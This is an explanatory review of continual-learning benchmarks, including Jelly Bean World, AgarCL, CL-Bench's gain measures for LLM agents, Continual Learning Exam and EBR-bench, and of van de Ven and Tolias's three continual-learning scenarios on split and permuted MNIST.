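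An experiment by Anand and Precup, which Meinert and colleagues describe, shows that all three can be met at once. In Jelly Bean World, an endless grid that never resets, an agent collects or avoids objects. The objects' rewards change on a fixed schedule that the agent is not shown. The agent splits each value estimate into a part that changes slowly, to retain what stays true, and a part that changes fast, to follow current conditions.

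### A world of beans

Meinert and colleagues base their proposed benchmark on the design of Jelly Bean World. The agent moves around a grid and sees a 25 by 25 area of squares around it. It has two reserves, satiety and hydration, which start at 100 and fall by 0.1 per step. It receives a penalty whenever either is below zero. It also earns up to one point per step for standing in bright light, which moves across the world in slow bands.

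Beans lie on about one square in a hundred and come in four kinds. An ordinary bean adds 3 to satiety, a hydration bean adds 10 to hydration, and a bitter bean reduces reward by 10 points. A salty bean adds 10 to satiety at once and takes 10 from hydration ten steps later. It provides 100 steps' worth of satiety, compared with 30 for an ordinary bean, so it is worth eating if the agent has a hydration bean ready. The agent can carry one bean and must remember which kind it picked up.

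Each kind of bean has a different colour in different regions, but no colour ever stands for two kinds. Eaten beans do not grow back, so the agent has to move on and learn new colours, and it may come back to old ones. Its route determines when this happens. Its reserves last about 1,000 steps if it eats nothing, so it can learn what the beans do long before that knowledge affects its reward.

Meinert and colleagues have not yet run learning agents on this benchmark or settled how long a run should last. They acknowledge that a failure may expose a real weakness but a success supports only a narrow claim, because any evaluation covers a finite part of a life and cannot show that the agent would have kept learning. In related theoretical work, Abel and colleagues prove that no general procedure can decide, given an agent and an environment, whether the agent will ever settle on one behaviour.

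A developer could also train an agent on thousands of copies of the bean world before its single official lifetime. Meinert and colleagues suspect that a sufficiently large language-model agent could solve the game while learning little during that lifetime. They ask entrants to disclose all earlier training and to report separately how efficiently the agent learned during the official lifetime.

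### A failure that takes thousands of tasks to appear

The strongest experimental argument for long tests concerns loss of plasticity, the gradual decline of a network's ability to learn new things. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) studied it in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained a network to distinguish thousands of pairs of classes, one pair after another, with 1,200 training images per pair and 250 passes through those images. They gave the network a new output layer for each pair and scored it only on the pair it had just trained on, so forgetting earlier pairs did not lower its score.

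The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early pairs, but by the 2,000th pair they had lost much of their ability to learn at every learning rate tried. Some learning rates that worked well on the first two pairs later left the network doing worse than a linear model, which has no hidden layers. Those learning rates would have looked good on a benchmark with only two tasks. Dohare and colleagues found a similar decline on reinforcement-learning problems and across many variations of network and algorithm.

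Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps the network the same size but regularly gives fresh random weights to a few of the units that contribute least. The method needs no task boundaries.

These results are good evidence for long tests and weaker evidence for unbroken ones. Meinert and colleagues note that the image experiments signal each new task and that the reinforcement-learning ones use ordinary resets. A fixed sequence revealed the problem once it had 2,000 tasks instead of ten. The EWC result in MEAL fits this pattern, since performance collapsed between 10 kitchens and 100.

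### Agar.io without an ending

*The Cell Must Go On* (Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgarCL, an environment built from the online game Agar.io that is much richer than a grid of beans. The player steers a round cell in a flat arena. The cell grows by swallowing food pellets, worth one unit of mass each, and by absorbing smaller cells, while larger cells try to absorb it. It can split in two, which helps it catch faster prey but leaves smaller pieces that others can eat. Viruses burst large cells into fragments. Each cell loses 0.2% of its mass per second, so a player that stops eating shrinks. The reward at each step is the change in the player's mass.

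The world changes as the player grows. Speed is 100 divided by mass to the power 0.439, so a cell of mass 1,000 moves at about a fifth of the speed of a new cell of mass 25. The view also zooms out, changing how everything looks. None of this happens at a task boundary, and much of it results from the agent's own success.

Mohamed and colleagues call the game non-episodic, even though a player that gets eaten comes back at mass 25, because nothing else resets. The cell that ate the player keeps the mass it gained. A good enough player could also survive forever.

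The full game has 500 pellets, 10 viruses and 8 rival cells that follow hand-written rules. Mohamed and colleagues trained the standard algorithms DQN, PPO and SAC on it for 160 million frames, with ten runs each. Continual World also uses SAC. They took the settings from a smaller game, because tuning over the full run would have fitted the algorithms to that length. All three failed to learn an effective policy. Average final reward was 4 for DQN, 8 for PPO and 22 for SAC, compared with 0.06 for random play.

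*The Cell Must Go On* tests whether its game rewards continued learning by using an easier version, with 1,024 pellets that grow back five times as fast. PPO could learn a reasonable policy in this version. Copies of that policy frozen after 32 million and 48 million steps played well at first but eventually collapsed. The results are less clear with four rivals instead of eight. The main text describes a stable policy that survives freezing, but an appendix reports that the copy frozen at 32 million steps still collapsed, while the one frozen at 48 million did not collapse during the test.

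The collapse shows that PPO's policies at those two moments were not good enough to last. To meet Abel and colleagues' definition, it would have to show that no fixed policy could last. The rivals follow fixed rules, and in shorter one-against-one games the aggressive rival outgrew the PPO agent.

Many methods from the earlier comparisons, including EWC, could not be used in AgarCL because it has no task boundaries. Mohamed and colleagues instead added three remedies for lost plasticity to PPO in the easier game. Shrink and Perturb replaces each weight every 500,000 steps with 0.4 times its current value plus 0.2 times a new random value. ReDo resets nearly inactive units every two million steps. The third remedy was continual backpropagation. The table gives final scores averaged over ten runs.

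| Method | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 763 | 1,014 |
| With Shrink and Perturb | 2,074 | 1,868 |
| With continual backpropagation | 3,676 | 4,382 |
| With ReDo | 4,234 | 5,041 |

Of the four methods, only PPO began to decline before 100 million frames. The other three had averages three to six times higher, but the runs vary so much that each lead is only about two standard errors, so the benefit is likely but its size is very uncertain. Mohamed and colleagues used the settings recommended in the original papers and did not test whether lost plasticity caused PPO's decline. None of the methods played well, and they showed little sign of learning in the full game. Mohamed and colleagues suspect that the larger obstacles are exploration and connecting actions to much later consequences.

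### Finding out what went wrong

That last suspicion leads to the main objection to such tests, which is that when an agent does badly in an endless world, it is hard to say why. A fixed sequence gives a table of scores in which a falling column shows what the agent forgot, but AgarCL has no such columns. A falling score could mean that the agent lost a skill, kept it but failed to recognise when to use it, or wandered into a more dangerous part of the arena. Meinert and colleagues, who favour unbroken lifetimes, agree that a total score in AgarCL is hard to attribute to any one ability.

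One reply is to break the large problem into smaller ones. Mohamed and colleagues designed a set of mini-games, each with only some of the difficulties of the full game. They ran the pellet-collecting games both with and without resets, tuning each algorithm separately for each version. In the two simplest games, the pellets lie along a square path.

| Pellets on a path | DQN | PPO | SAC | Human |
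|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loss of mass, with resets | 642 | 605 | 546 | 700 |
| No loss of mass, without resets | 619 | 335 | 419 | 700 |
| Loss of mass, with resets | 382 | 398 | 285 | 682 |
| Loss of mass, without resets | 0 | 0 | 2 | 682 |

With loss of mass, removing the resets reduced every algorithm's performance to almost nothing. Mohamed and colleagues explain that an agent that strays from the path and loses sight of it must find it again unaided, whereas a reset would put it back. The full game cannot provide such a specific diagnosis, which comes from short, separately tuned tasks. Supporters of unbroken worlds therefore also depend on the controlled design they criticise.

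Another reply is to keep the long run and add separate probes. One probe freezes a copy of the policy while the original keeps learning, to test the value of further learning. Meinert and colleagues also describe LoCA, a test that changes the reward in one place without telling the agent, then checks whether it revises its plans elsewhere. PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that plan with a learned model of the world, did poorly. Their models retained the outdated reward because of a large store of old experience, but emptying the store made them forget places they had not revisited. The cause is clear because only one thing changed, although LoCA still uses episodes rather than one unbroken lifetime.

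Meinert and colleagues propose a profile of measurements for the bean world instead of a single score. The evaluator would record, for example, whether the agent still knows a colour when it meets it again, and how quickly it recovers from its first shortage. These measurements capture something like forgetting and transfer without announcing any tasks. They are harder to compare between agents, because each agent's route determines which of these situations it meets and when. An agent that never returns to an old region is never tested on whether it remembers the colours there. To guarantee that every agent is tested, the evaluator would have to plan part of the route in advance, as in a fixed sequence.

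## The case for measuring what experience adds

Agents built on large language models pose a difficulty that hardly arises with small networks trained from scratch. They know so much before a test begins that they can do well on a sequence of tasks without learning anything from it. Meinert and colleagues foresaw this for their bean world, and Asawa and colleagues made it the central concern of Continual Learning Bench, or CL-Bench, which they released in June 2026. (An unrelated benchmark called CL-bench tests whether models can use new knowledge supplied in a prompt.)

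An agent's score on a sequence of problems doesn't by itself show how much the agent learned. Suppose one agent solves 80% of the problems and another solves 50%. If the first would also solve 80% without experience of the earlier problems, and the second would then solve only 20%, only the second learned from the sequence. Asawa and colleagues therefore also report gain, the difference between an agent's scores in stateful and stateless runs.

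Two benchmarks from 2025 had already tested language-model agents on ordered sequences of tasks. LifelongAgentBench, by Zheng and colleagues, sets tasks on databases, operating systems and knowledge graphs and tests whether skills from one task help with later ones. SWE-Bench-CL, by Joshi, Chowdhury and Uysal, does something similar for programming. Asawa and colleagues object that LifelongAgentBench builds its tasks around skills listed in advance, such as using particular database commands, which a well-trained model may already have. They consider SWE-Bench-CL the closest predecessor to their own benchmark, but say that its pass-or-fail score had saturated, which leaves little room for experience to improve it.

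### What a sequence needs before it can reveal learning

Asawa and colleagues include a sequence in CL-Bench only if it meets three criteria. First, it must have what they call "headroom," meaning that every system should start well below the best possible score and the knowledge it lacks must be specific to the sequence. If general training could supply that knowledge, a stronger model would look the same as a better learner. Second, the problems must share a hidden structure that nobody explains to the agent, such as the layout of a codebase or the habits of a poker opponent. Third, early problems must give feedback that helps with later ones, such as error messages or failed tests.

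Two of the researchers check each proposed sequence against these criteria. Two or three specialists in the field then judge whether the work is realistic, whether knowledge from early steps is useful later and whether improvement would be large enough to measure. They spent an average of 2.14 hours on each round of review.

Asawa and colleagues say these criteria make it impossible to build a sequence from existing benchmark problems, because benchmark designers usually pick problems that are independent of one another. Yet their own software sequence uses 19 bug reports from SWE-bench, a collection of programming problems. The reports come from two projects, so there is shared structure to learn, but the code is public and a model may have seen it in training. GPT-5.4, working on each report with no memory of the others, earned about 9.5 of the 19 available points. Keeping the whole conversation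 added 0.7 points, with a standard error of 2.0, so there is no clear evidence that this agent learned anything from the sequence.

### Forty questions about an unfamiliar database

The database sequence fits the criteria better. Its ten tables hold real Amazon data on 50,000 office products, 50,000 electronics products and 50,000 musical instruments. The designers abbreviated the column names, so that vrf records whether a purchase was verified. They stored electronics prices in whole cents and the other prices in dollars. Electronics has no table of product attributes, and musical instruments has no table of categories, so a query that works for one group may fail for another. The designers also added decoys, such as an outdated average rating for 30% of the office products.

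The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries on each question before answering. A correct answer earns

$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{queries used}}{15}$$

and a wrong answer earns nothing. Question 8, for instance, asks how many verified purchases the electronics data contains. An agent that has already learned which table and column to use needs one query and earns 0.93. An agent starting cold needs two or three, and three would earn it 0.80.

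The difference on such a question is small, but agents without prior experience often fail and score zero. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran with its full conversation history, much of the benefit of experience came from avoiding these zeros rather than from answering in fewer and fewer queries.

The migration comes after question 20, without warning. Electronics get a new column with updated prices, while the old price column stays in place. The dates for musical instruments move to new columns, and 30% of the old values disappear. An agent that queries the old price column gets an outdated price and no error message, so it has to notice that something it learned earlier is no longer true. Asawa and colleagues found that the systems they tested often kept early mistaken beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

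### From reward to gain

With $sf$ for the stateful run and $sl$ for the stateless one, the gain on problem $t$ is

$$g_t = r_t^{sf} - r_t^{sl}$$

A question that is hard for this agent is hard in both runs, so the subtraction removes most of the effect of difficulty. To combine sequences with different scales, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the room that the agent had for improvement:

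$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\bar r^{sf} - \bar r^{sl}}{r_{max} - \bar r^{sl}}$$

Here $\bar r^{sf}$ and $\bar r^{sl}$ are the average rewards with and without experience, and $r_{max}$ is the highest possible average. If an agent averages 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1.0, its normalised gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25%. In the benchmark, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.205 on the database questions without experience and 0.551 with it, so its normalised gain was 0.346/0.795, about 44%.

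Dividing by the room for improvement favours agents that start high. An agent that rises from 0.80 to 0.95 improves by the same 0.15, but its normalised gain is 75%. The percentages also depend on how realistic the maximum is. To score 1.0 on the database, an agent would have to answer all 40 questions correctly without running any queries. An agent that knew the database perfectly and used one query per question would score 0.93. For poker, by contrast, the maximum comes from simulating an expert who knows how each opponent plays.

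CL-Bench also reports normalised reward, which replaces the agent's own stateless score with a fixed one, that of GPT-5.4:

$$\text{normalised reward} = \frac{\bar r^{sf} - \bar r^{\text{GPT-5.4}}}{r_{max} - \bar r^{\text{GPT-5.4}}}$$

Normalised reward measures how well the agent performs after its experience, and normalised gain measures how much the experience helped. If GPT-5.4 scores 0.50 without experience, the agent that rose from 0.40 to 0.55 has a normalised reward of 10%. A second agent that rose only from 0.60 to 0.62 has a normalised reward of 24% but a normalised gain of 5%.

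### Six kinds of work

The benchmark has 301 problems in six sequences.

| Sequence | Problems | What experience can teach | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels exist, including silent ones | Overlap with the channels really in use |
| Software | 19 bug reports | Layout and tests of two projects | Correct fixes in few steps |
| Epidemiology | 20 sets of patient data | What drives survival in a fictional disease | Improvement on a crude estimate |
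| Database | 40 questions | Table structure and data formats | Correct answers with few queries |
| Poker | 120 hands | Fixed habits of three kinds of opponent | Average profit |
| Sales forecasting | 12 years | Growth rates by product and city | Accuracy of five-year forecasts |

Asawa and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model and software. The simplest uses in-context learning (ICL), keeping the entire conversation in the model's input. The notepad agent rewrites a set of notes at every step. Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE updates a playbook after each problem. Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, keep one long conversation and condense it as it grows. Every system except Codex ran five times on each sequence. Between runs, the researchers shuffled the problems within each stage where the design allowed.

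The table gives the averages over the six sequences for ten of the twelve combinations, with the cost of one full run.

| System | Model | Normalised reward (%) | Normalised gain (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 | 25.4 | $30.4 |
| ICL | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 20.1 | $18.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 | 23.9 | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 20.2 | $18.3 |
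| ICL | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2 | 19.5 | $49.6 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0 | 7.8 | $14.3 |
| ICL | Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0 | 16.4 | $7.6 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 8.6 | $62.8 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 | 18.2 | $31.5 |
| ICL | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6 | 6.2 | $15.2 |

ICL with Sonnet 4.6 has the highest score on both measures. ACE costs twice as much and achieves about a third of the gain. Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the conversation works better than dedicated memory software, and that even the best system achieves only a quarter of its possible improvement.

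The evidence against memory software is uneven. With GPT-5.4, ACE and the notepad did clearly worse than ICL, but Mem0 had the same gain as ICL, and the 95% intervals for reward, 15.1 ± 6.4 and 20.1 ± 9.1, overlap widely. ICL may also benefit from the short sequences, because a model can often fit the whole history of tens of problems in its input but could not do so for months of work.

The uncertainty about gain is also larger than the published margins, because the researchers ran each stateless baseline only once. They reason that the order of problems cannot affect an agent that remembers nothing, but a language model can still give different answers to the same question. The margins for gain on individual sequences are the same as those for reward, so they leave out this variation. On the database, the stateless totals of the five systems that use GPT-5.4 ranged from 3.5 to 6.0 points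 out of 40. Software differences and chance may both contribute to that range, and a single run of each system cannot separate their effects.

Experience helped much more on some sequences than on others. In sales forecasting, ICL with Sonnet 4.6 pulled ahead of its stateless version by the third forecast and stayed ahead. In epidemiology, its gain was close to zero, and no system learned the hidden structure, although the specialists judged it learnable. In poker, the notepad agent with Sonnet 4.6 did worse with experience. Over 120 hands, it won 317 big blinds (the larger of poker's two forced bets) when it treated each hand separately and 115 when it kept notes.

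### When reward and gain pick different winners

Which notepad agent looks better depends on the measure. The version with GPT-5.4 has the higher reward (8.0% versus 3.5%), but the version with Sonnet 4.6 has the higher gain (18.2% versus 7.8%). Someone choosing an agent for the work would take GPT-5.4, while someone studying how agents learn from notes would look more closely at Sonnet 4.6.

Both gaps come from the epidemiology sequence, where an agent scores below zero if its survival estimates are worse than assigning every group of patients the study's overall average. The Sonnet 4.6 agent's total rose from −1.58 without notes to −0.78 with them, which counts as a substantial gain although its estimates were still worse than using the average. The GPT-5.4 agent's total fell from 1.38 to 0.48 with notes, but was still higher than Sonnet 4.6's. Averaged over the other five sequences, Sonnet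 4.6 leads on reward, about 20% to 14%, and the two are level on gain at about 19%. A single sequence, on which no system learned the hidden structure, can therefore reverse the ranking on reward and create a ten-point gap on gain.

By late November 2026, this disagreement had disappeared from the public leaderboard that Asawa and colleagues maintain with the company Snorkel AI. The leaderboard's averages differ from those in the paper, and the Sonnet 4.6 notepad is ahead on both reward (13.2% to 10.4%) and gain (18.2% to 15.6%). Reward and gain now rank Mem0 and ICL differently instead. With GPT-5.4, ICL has the higher reward (18.9% to 14.8%) and Mem0 has the higher gain (22.4% to 18.9%).

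The CL-Bench leaderboard still has the same twelve systems, and their newest model is Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026. Snorkel AI's leaderboards for other benchmarks already include models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. CL-Bench therefore gives no evidence on whether the newest models learn better from experience.

### Carrying knowledge across a change

Gain can come from adapting quickly to current conditions or from bringing useful knowledge into new ones. To separate these, Asawa and colleagues use the points at which a sequence changes, such as a new poker opponent or the database migration. They call each stretch between changes a variant. Gain on the first problem of every variant counts towards stability, because the agent has had no feedback on the new conditions yet. Gain on all the remaining problems counts towards plasticity. For the stability part,

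$$\hat g_{stab} = f_B \cdot \frac{\bar r_B^{sf} - \bar r_B^{sl}}{r_{max} - \bar r^{sl}}$$

where $B$ is the set of first problems and $f_B$ is their share of the sequence. The plasticity part uses the same formula for the remaining problems, and the two parts add up to the normalised gain.

The notepad with Sonnet 4.6 had the most stability, while ICL and Claude Code had the most plasticity. ACE and ICL with GPT-5.4 had almost no stability, which suggests that their gains came from repeated exposure to the same conditions.

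This split is based on very few problems. The migration divides the database sequence into two variants, so its stability depends only on questions 1 and 21, and the agent has no experience to carry over at question 1. Stability is also narrower here than it is for classifiers, because it measures whether old knowledge helps at the start of something new, not whether the agent can still do the old work. Poker comes closer to testing retention because two of the three opponents return later in the sequence.

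The transcript of one sales run shows an agent giving two small changes in feedback more weight than years of sales history. After scoring 0.945 on a forecast, it decided that it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed frame in New York and forecast flat sales of about 228 a year. The next score was 0.936, so it decided that it had underestimated the same product and forecast growth from 321 to 580 over five years.

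In an epidemiology run, an agent with detailed notes reached the fifteenth dataset, which lacked the variables that define 28 of the 36 patient groups. The agent had seen those variables in earlier studies, but it decided the groups belonged to some other study and gave all 28 the same estimate.

Asawa and colleagues acknowledge some limits of CL-Bench. Its sequences are short compared with months of deployment, and longer ones would cost more and be harder to check. None of the tested methods changes the model's weights, so the results don't show whether further training would work better than notes. In the conference talk *Beyond Static Intelligence*, Asawa (2026) describes plans for longer tasks, open-source models and methods that update weights. The admission criteria are another limit because they select work in which experience ought to help, and researchers dispute how much of that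 kind of structure ordinary work contains.

### An exam without a memory-free control

*Continual Learning Exam*, which appeared in October 2026, has far broader coverage than CL-Bench but does not measure gain in this sense. Its 120 tasks cover 89 professional roles, and each task has five levels, which are connected assignments. In one task, the agent works for a team whose chips contain an old version of a processor design. It first lists which later bug fixes affect those chips, then uses the list to investigate a faulty counter. It then adapts the fixes to the old design, prepares a security review and finally writes a notice of known faults for customers. Nineteen simulated applications, such as email and file storage, keep the agent's changes from level to level.

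A grading agent checks each submission against a list of requirements, averaging 27 per level, and a submission that misses any of them fails the level. The software around the model keeps its memory between tasks, but files and applications reset for each task.

Every combination of model and software took the exam twice, once with a single attempt at each level and once with retries. In the run with retries, an agent that failed a level received feedback on which broad requirement it had missed and could revise its work and resubmit. Feedback and retries raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. Claude Code rose from 42.2% to 47.7% with Opus 5 and from 27.0% to 40.2% with Sonnet 5.

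These increases do not show how much the agents learned from earlier tasks. A second attempt helps even an agent that remembers nothing from those tasks, and the feedback is about the work the agent is about to resubmit. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that isolating the value of retained knowledge would require another run in which the agent is reset to its initial knowledge before each task.

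Scores at successive levels cannot measure what a system gains from experience. Because each level unlocks the next, the pass rate cannot rise at later levels, however much a system learns. In the runs with feedback, the median system passed level 1 in 62.5% of tasks and all five levels in 8.3%.

The missing control also makes it hard to interpret differences between software systems. With feedback, six models passed an average of 28.2% of levels in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. Hermes-Agent may have retained more useful experience, or it may have helped the models use files and applications better.

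### Ten rounds of the same board game

*Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* has an agent repeat one long task, playing a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, chose the game because few people play it, so models are unlikely to have memorised it, and because it demands planning and careful play but little spatial reasoning.

The agent plays the first five days of the game's story and can complete up to 21 objectives. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play the same five days. The agent has the rulebook, a card search tool and a folder for notes. By default it plays ten times, and its score is the better of its last two attempts. When the conversation reaches 250,000 tokens (pieces of words), the software condenses it, so specific lessons remain mainly in the notes.

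At the launch in July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over 30 attempts. In this game, a player's remaining cards serve as health, time and resources, and "fatigue" removes them. An expert loses about 0.6 cards to fatigue per round and a random player loses 3.5, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each lost 2.1.

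The agents also tried few of the 32 broad types of deck available, even though most of their attempts did not count towards the score. When Epoch AI gave them an expert's advice, they completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives, and a later, more detailed guide helped more. So the agents could use some lessons that they had failed to discover themselves.

Scores had nevertheless risen modestly over the previous year, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 and from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.8. Epoch AI attributes the rise to higher starting scores and reports no sign that the newer models learned better during the test. Anyone comparing only final scores could have mistaken the more capable models for better learners.

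Later that month, Epoch AI added its own measure of learning:

$$\text{learning score} = \text{score with ten attempts} - \text{score with only two attempts}$$

The agent with two attempts knows it must score as high as possible right away. Both versions receive the better of two scores, so a lucky second try does not count as learning. Unlike a stateless run in CL-Bench, the short run still allows some learning, because the agent can take notes during its first attempt. The measure therefore captures the gain from the eight extra attempts.

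Generality Labs, which Epoch AI hired to audit the benchmark, praised its design as a game but argued that the setup limited the agents' ability to learn. The agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. The auditors suggested making agents reorganise their notes regularly and warning them before the software condensed the conversation. Epoch AI declined because it wants to know how well models manage their own notes with little help.

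The software's settings can affect scores as much as practice does. Epoch AI changed the limit at which the conversation was condensed. With the lower limit, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or nearly three objectives out of 21, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower.

In September, GPT-6 Astra found a way to exploit one powerful card and, according to Epoch AI's page on its researcher Benjamin Ou, scored perfectly in more than half its attempts. Epoch AI then banned the card, saying it let players avoid the travel and fatigue decisions the benchmark was meant to test. It acknowledges that the strategy was legitimate and that the best human player had also used it. Finding such a card could reasonably count as learning, so the ban narrows what the benchmark measures.

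The result from July no longer holds. By October, Epoch AI had found that Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten attempts than with two in one experimental setting, while other leading models gained between two and three. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou identifies Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten attempts.

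The comparison with people is less exact than that title suggests. Epoch AI recruited 15 participants, two of whom dropped out, and could not test the same person both with and without practice, so it measured improvement by subtracting each person's best score in the first two attempts from their best in the last two. The participants knew that their early attempts did not count, which may have lowered those scores and made the improvement look larger, although Epoch AI saw nobody treat an early attempt as a throwaway. If the improvement is inflated, the models' learning is closer to people's than the comparison implies.

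## Whether the learner is told which task it faces

Two evaluations can use the same tasks in the same order and still test different abilities if only one tells the learner which task it faces. Agents in Continual World are told which task they face, while those in CL-Bench are not told about the database migration. The same method can look nearly perfect with a task label and do no better than plain training without one.

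### Three questions about one digit

Van de Ven and Tolias (2019) gave the standard demonstration in *Three scenarios for continual learning*. They trained networks on split MNIST, one pair of digits after another, and varied the question they asked at the end. For an image of a 1, the questions were the following.

| Condition | Task label | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Given | 0 or 1? | 1 |
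| Domain-incremental | Withheld, not needed | First or second of its pair? | Second |
| Class-incremental | Withheld, to be inferred | Which digit, from 0 to 9? | 1 |

In the task-incremental condition, the network is told the pair and only has to choose between its two digits. In the domain-incremental condition, it has to say whether the digit comes first or second in its pair. It can do this without knowing the pair, because the first digits are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, so it only has to tell even digits from odd ones. In the class-incremental condition, a network that names the right digit has also, at least implicitly, identified its pair.

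In 2022, van de Ven and colleagues wrote the conditions as three functions for the network to learn. With $x$ for the image, $c$ for the task and $y$ for the position within the pair, they are

$$(x, c) \to y \qquad\quad x \to y \qquad\quad x \to (c, y)$$

for task-, domain- and class-incremental learning respectively.

All three conditions describe the test but not what information the learner has during training. In both the 2019 and the 2022 experiments, the networks learned tasks with clear boundaries, and EWC used each boundary to compute which weights to protect. A method that does well without the task label at test may therefore have relied on that label throughout training. Van de Ven and colleagues recommend that anyone using the domain-incremental condition state whether the learner had labels or boundaries during training.

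### The same network under each condition

Van de Ven and Tolias gave every method the same network, with two hidden layers of 400 units, and 2,000 training steps per pair of digits. They ran each experiment with 20 random seeds. Each pair had its own output head when the task label was given. Otherwise, all tasks shared one output layer, with two outputs in the domain-incremental condition and one for each digit in the class-incremental condition.

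Their comparison includes two ways of rehearsing old tasks without storing old images. Learning without Forgetting saves a copy of the network before each task, runs the current images through that copy, and trains the network to keep matching the copy's outputs. When the task is to learn 2s and 3s, this also trains the network to reproduce its old outputs for 0 and 1 on those images. Generative replay instead trains a second network to produce imitations of earlier digits, and the saved copy labels each one. In the version with distillation, the label is the copy's full set of probabilities, such as 90% for a 7 and 8% for a 1, instead of only the most probable digit.

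The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, over the five tasks at the end of training. Synaptic Intelligence, by Zenke and colleagues, is a method similar to EWC.

| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 87.2 | 59.2 | 19.9 |
| EWC | 98.6 | 64.0 | 20.0 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 99.1 | 65.4 | 20.0 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 99.6 | 71.5 | 23.9 |
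| Generative replay | 99.5 | 95.7 | 90.8 |
| Generative replay with distillation | 99.6 | 96.8 | 91.8 |
| Joint training | 99.7 | 98.4 | 97.9 |

EWC closes 92% of the gap between plain and joint training when the evaluator gives the task label, 12% in the domain-incremental condition and almost none in the class-incremental one. Generative replay with distillation closes more than 99%, 96% and 92% in the same three conditions. The five continual learning methods in the table are within one percentage point of each other when the task label is given, but differ by up to 72 points when the network must name the digit without it.

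Poor tuning does not explain EWC's failure. Van de Ven and Tolias tried a wide range of penalty strengths and kept the one that scored best on the test images, which if anything favours EWC.

### Why EWC ends at 20%

While the network trains on 8s and 9s, every correct answer is 8 or 9, so raising those two outputs and lowering the other eight reduces the error on every training image. EWC protects the weights that mattered for telling 0 from 1, but the network never had to tell a 1 from a 9, so there are no weights for that distinction to protect. By the end it answers 8 or 9 for nearly every image and scores 20%, because it gets only the last of the five pairs right.

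Van de Ven and colleagues hypothesize that penalties fail in the class-incremental condition because preserving "0 or 1?" and then learning "2 or 3?" does not teach a network to separate a 1 from a 2. Replay does teach this, because imitations or stored images of old digits appear in the same training batch as the new ones.

*Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning* (Farquhar and Gal, 2018) reports an experiment on split MNIST, in which networks with one shared output layer learned the ten digits two at a time. Networks trained with two regularisation methods, EWC and VCL, classified only the most recent pair correctly, while generative replay was nearly perfect. Farquhar and Gal then kept the training the same but blocked every output at test time except the two for the correct pair, and all the methods succeeded. The regularised networks could still tell a 0 from a 1, but they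 could not recognise which pair an image belonged to.

The class-incremental question therefore combines two separate problems. *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* (2022) divides it in this way, and for split MNIST the formula reads

$$P(\text{digit} \mid \text{image}) = P(\text{pair} \mid \text{image}) \times P(\text{digit} \mid \text{image}, \text{pair})$$

The first factor is the probability the learner gives to the right task, and the second is the probability it gives to the right answer within that task. A learner that finds the right pair for 60% of images, and then the right digit for 99% of those, answers about 59% correctly. Raising the 99% to 100% would add less than one point, while raising the 60% to 70% would add about ten. EWC scored 98.6% when given the label, which suggests that it almost always chose the right digit within a pair and that nearly all of its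 errors without the label came from choosing the wrong pair.

The same work shows that identifying an image's task is closely related to detecting when an image belongs to none of a task's classes. This suggests training a model for each task that both classifies its own images and rejects foreign ones, then comparing the models' outputs to choose a task for each new image. Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction*, argue that ordinary rejection methods ignore useful information because they assume that foreign images could be anything. A continual learner has information about its other tasks and may have stored examples of them, so it can estimate whether an image fits this task better than the others. *On the Discrimination and Consistency for Exemplar-Free Class Incremental Learning* (2025) similarly criticizes separate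 models built on ordinary rejection for leaving the tasks isolated from one another.

Generative replay solves the problem on digits partly because digits are easy to imitate, as van de Ven and Tolias point out. In the 2022 comparison, it scored 90.4% on split MNIST in the class-incremental condition but only 9.7% on split CIFAR-100, where plain training scored about two points lower and EWC scored 8.2%. The best result on split CIFAR-100 was 46.8%, three points short of joint training. It came from a method that trains a small generative model for each class and picks the class whose model best fits the image. Like replay, this method lets the system compare classes that never appeared together, but it does so at test time rather than during training.

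### Scrambled digits give a different ranking

Van de Ven and Tolias also ran permuted MNIST under all three conditions, with ten tasks and a larger network. In the task-incremental condition, the evaluator tells the network which scrambling it used. In the domain-incremental condition, the network must identify the digit without being told the scrambling. In the class-incremental condition, it must identify both the digit and the scrambling, so there are 100 possible answers.

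| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 81.8 | 78.5 | 17.3 |
| EWC | 94.7 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 69.8 | 72.6 | 22.6 |
| Generative replay with distillation | 97.5 | 97.4 | 96.4 |
| Joint training | 97.7 | 97.6 | 97.6 |

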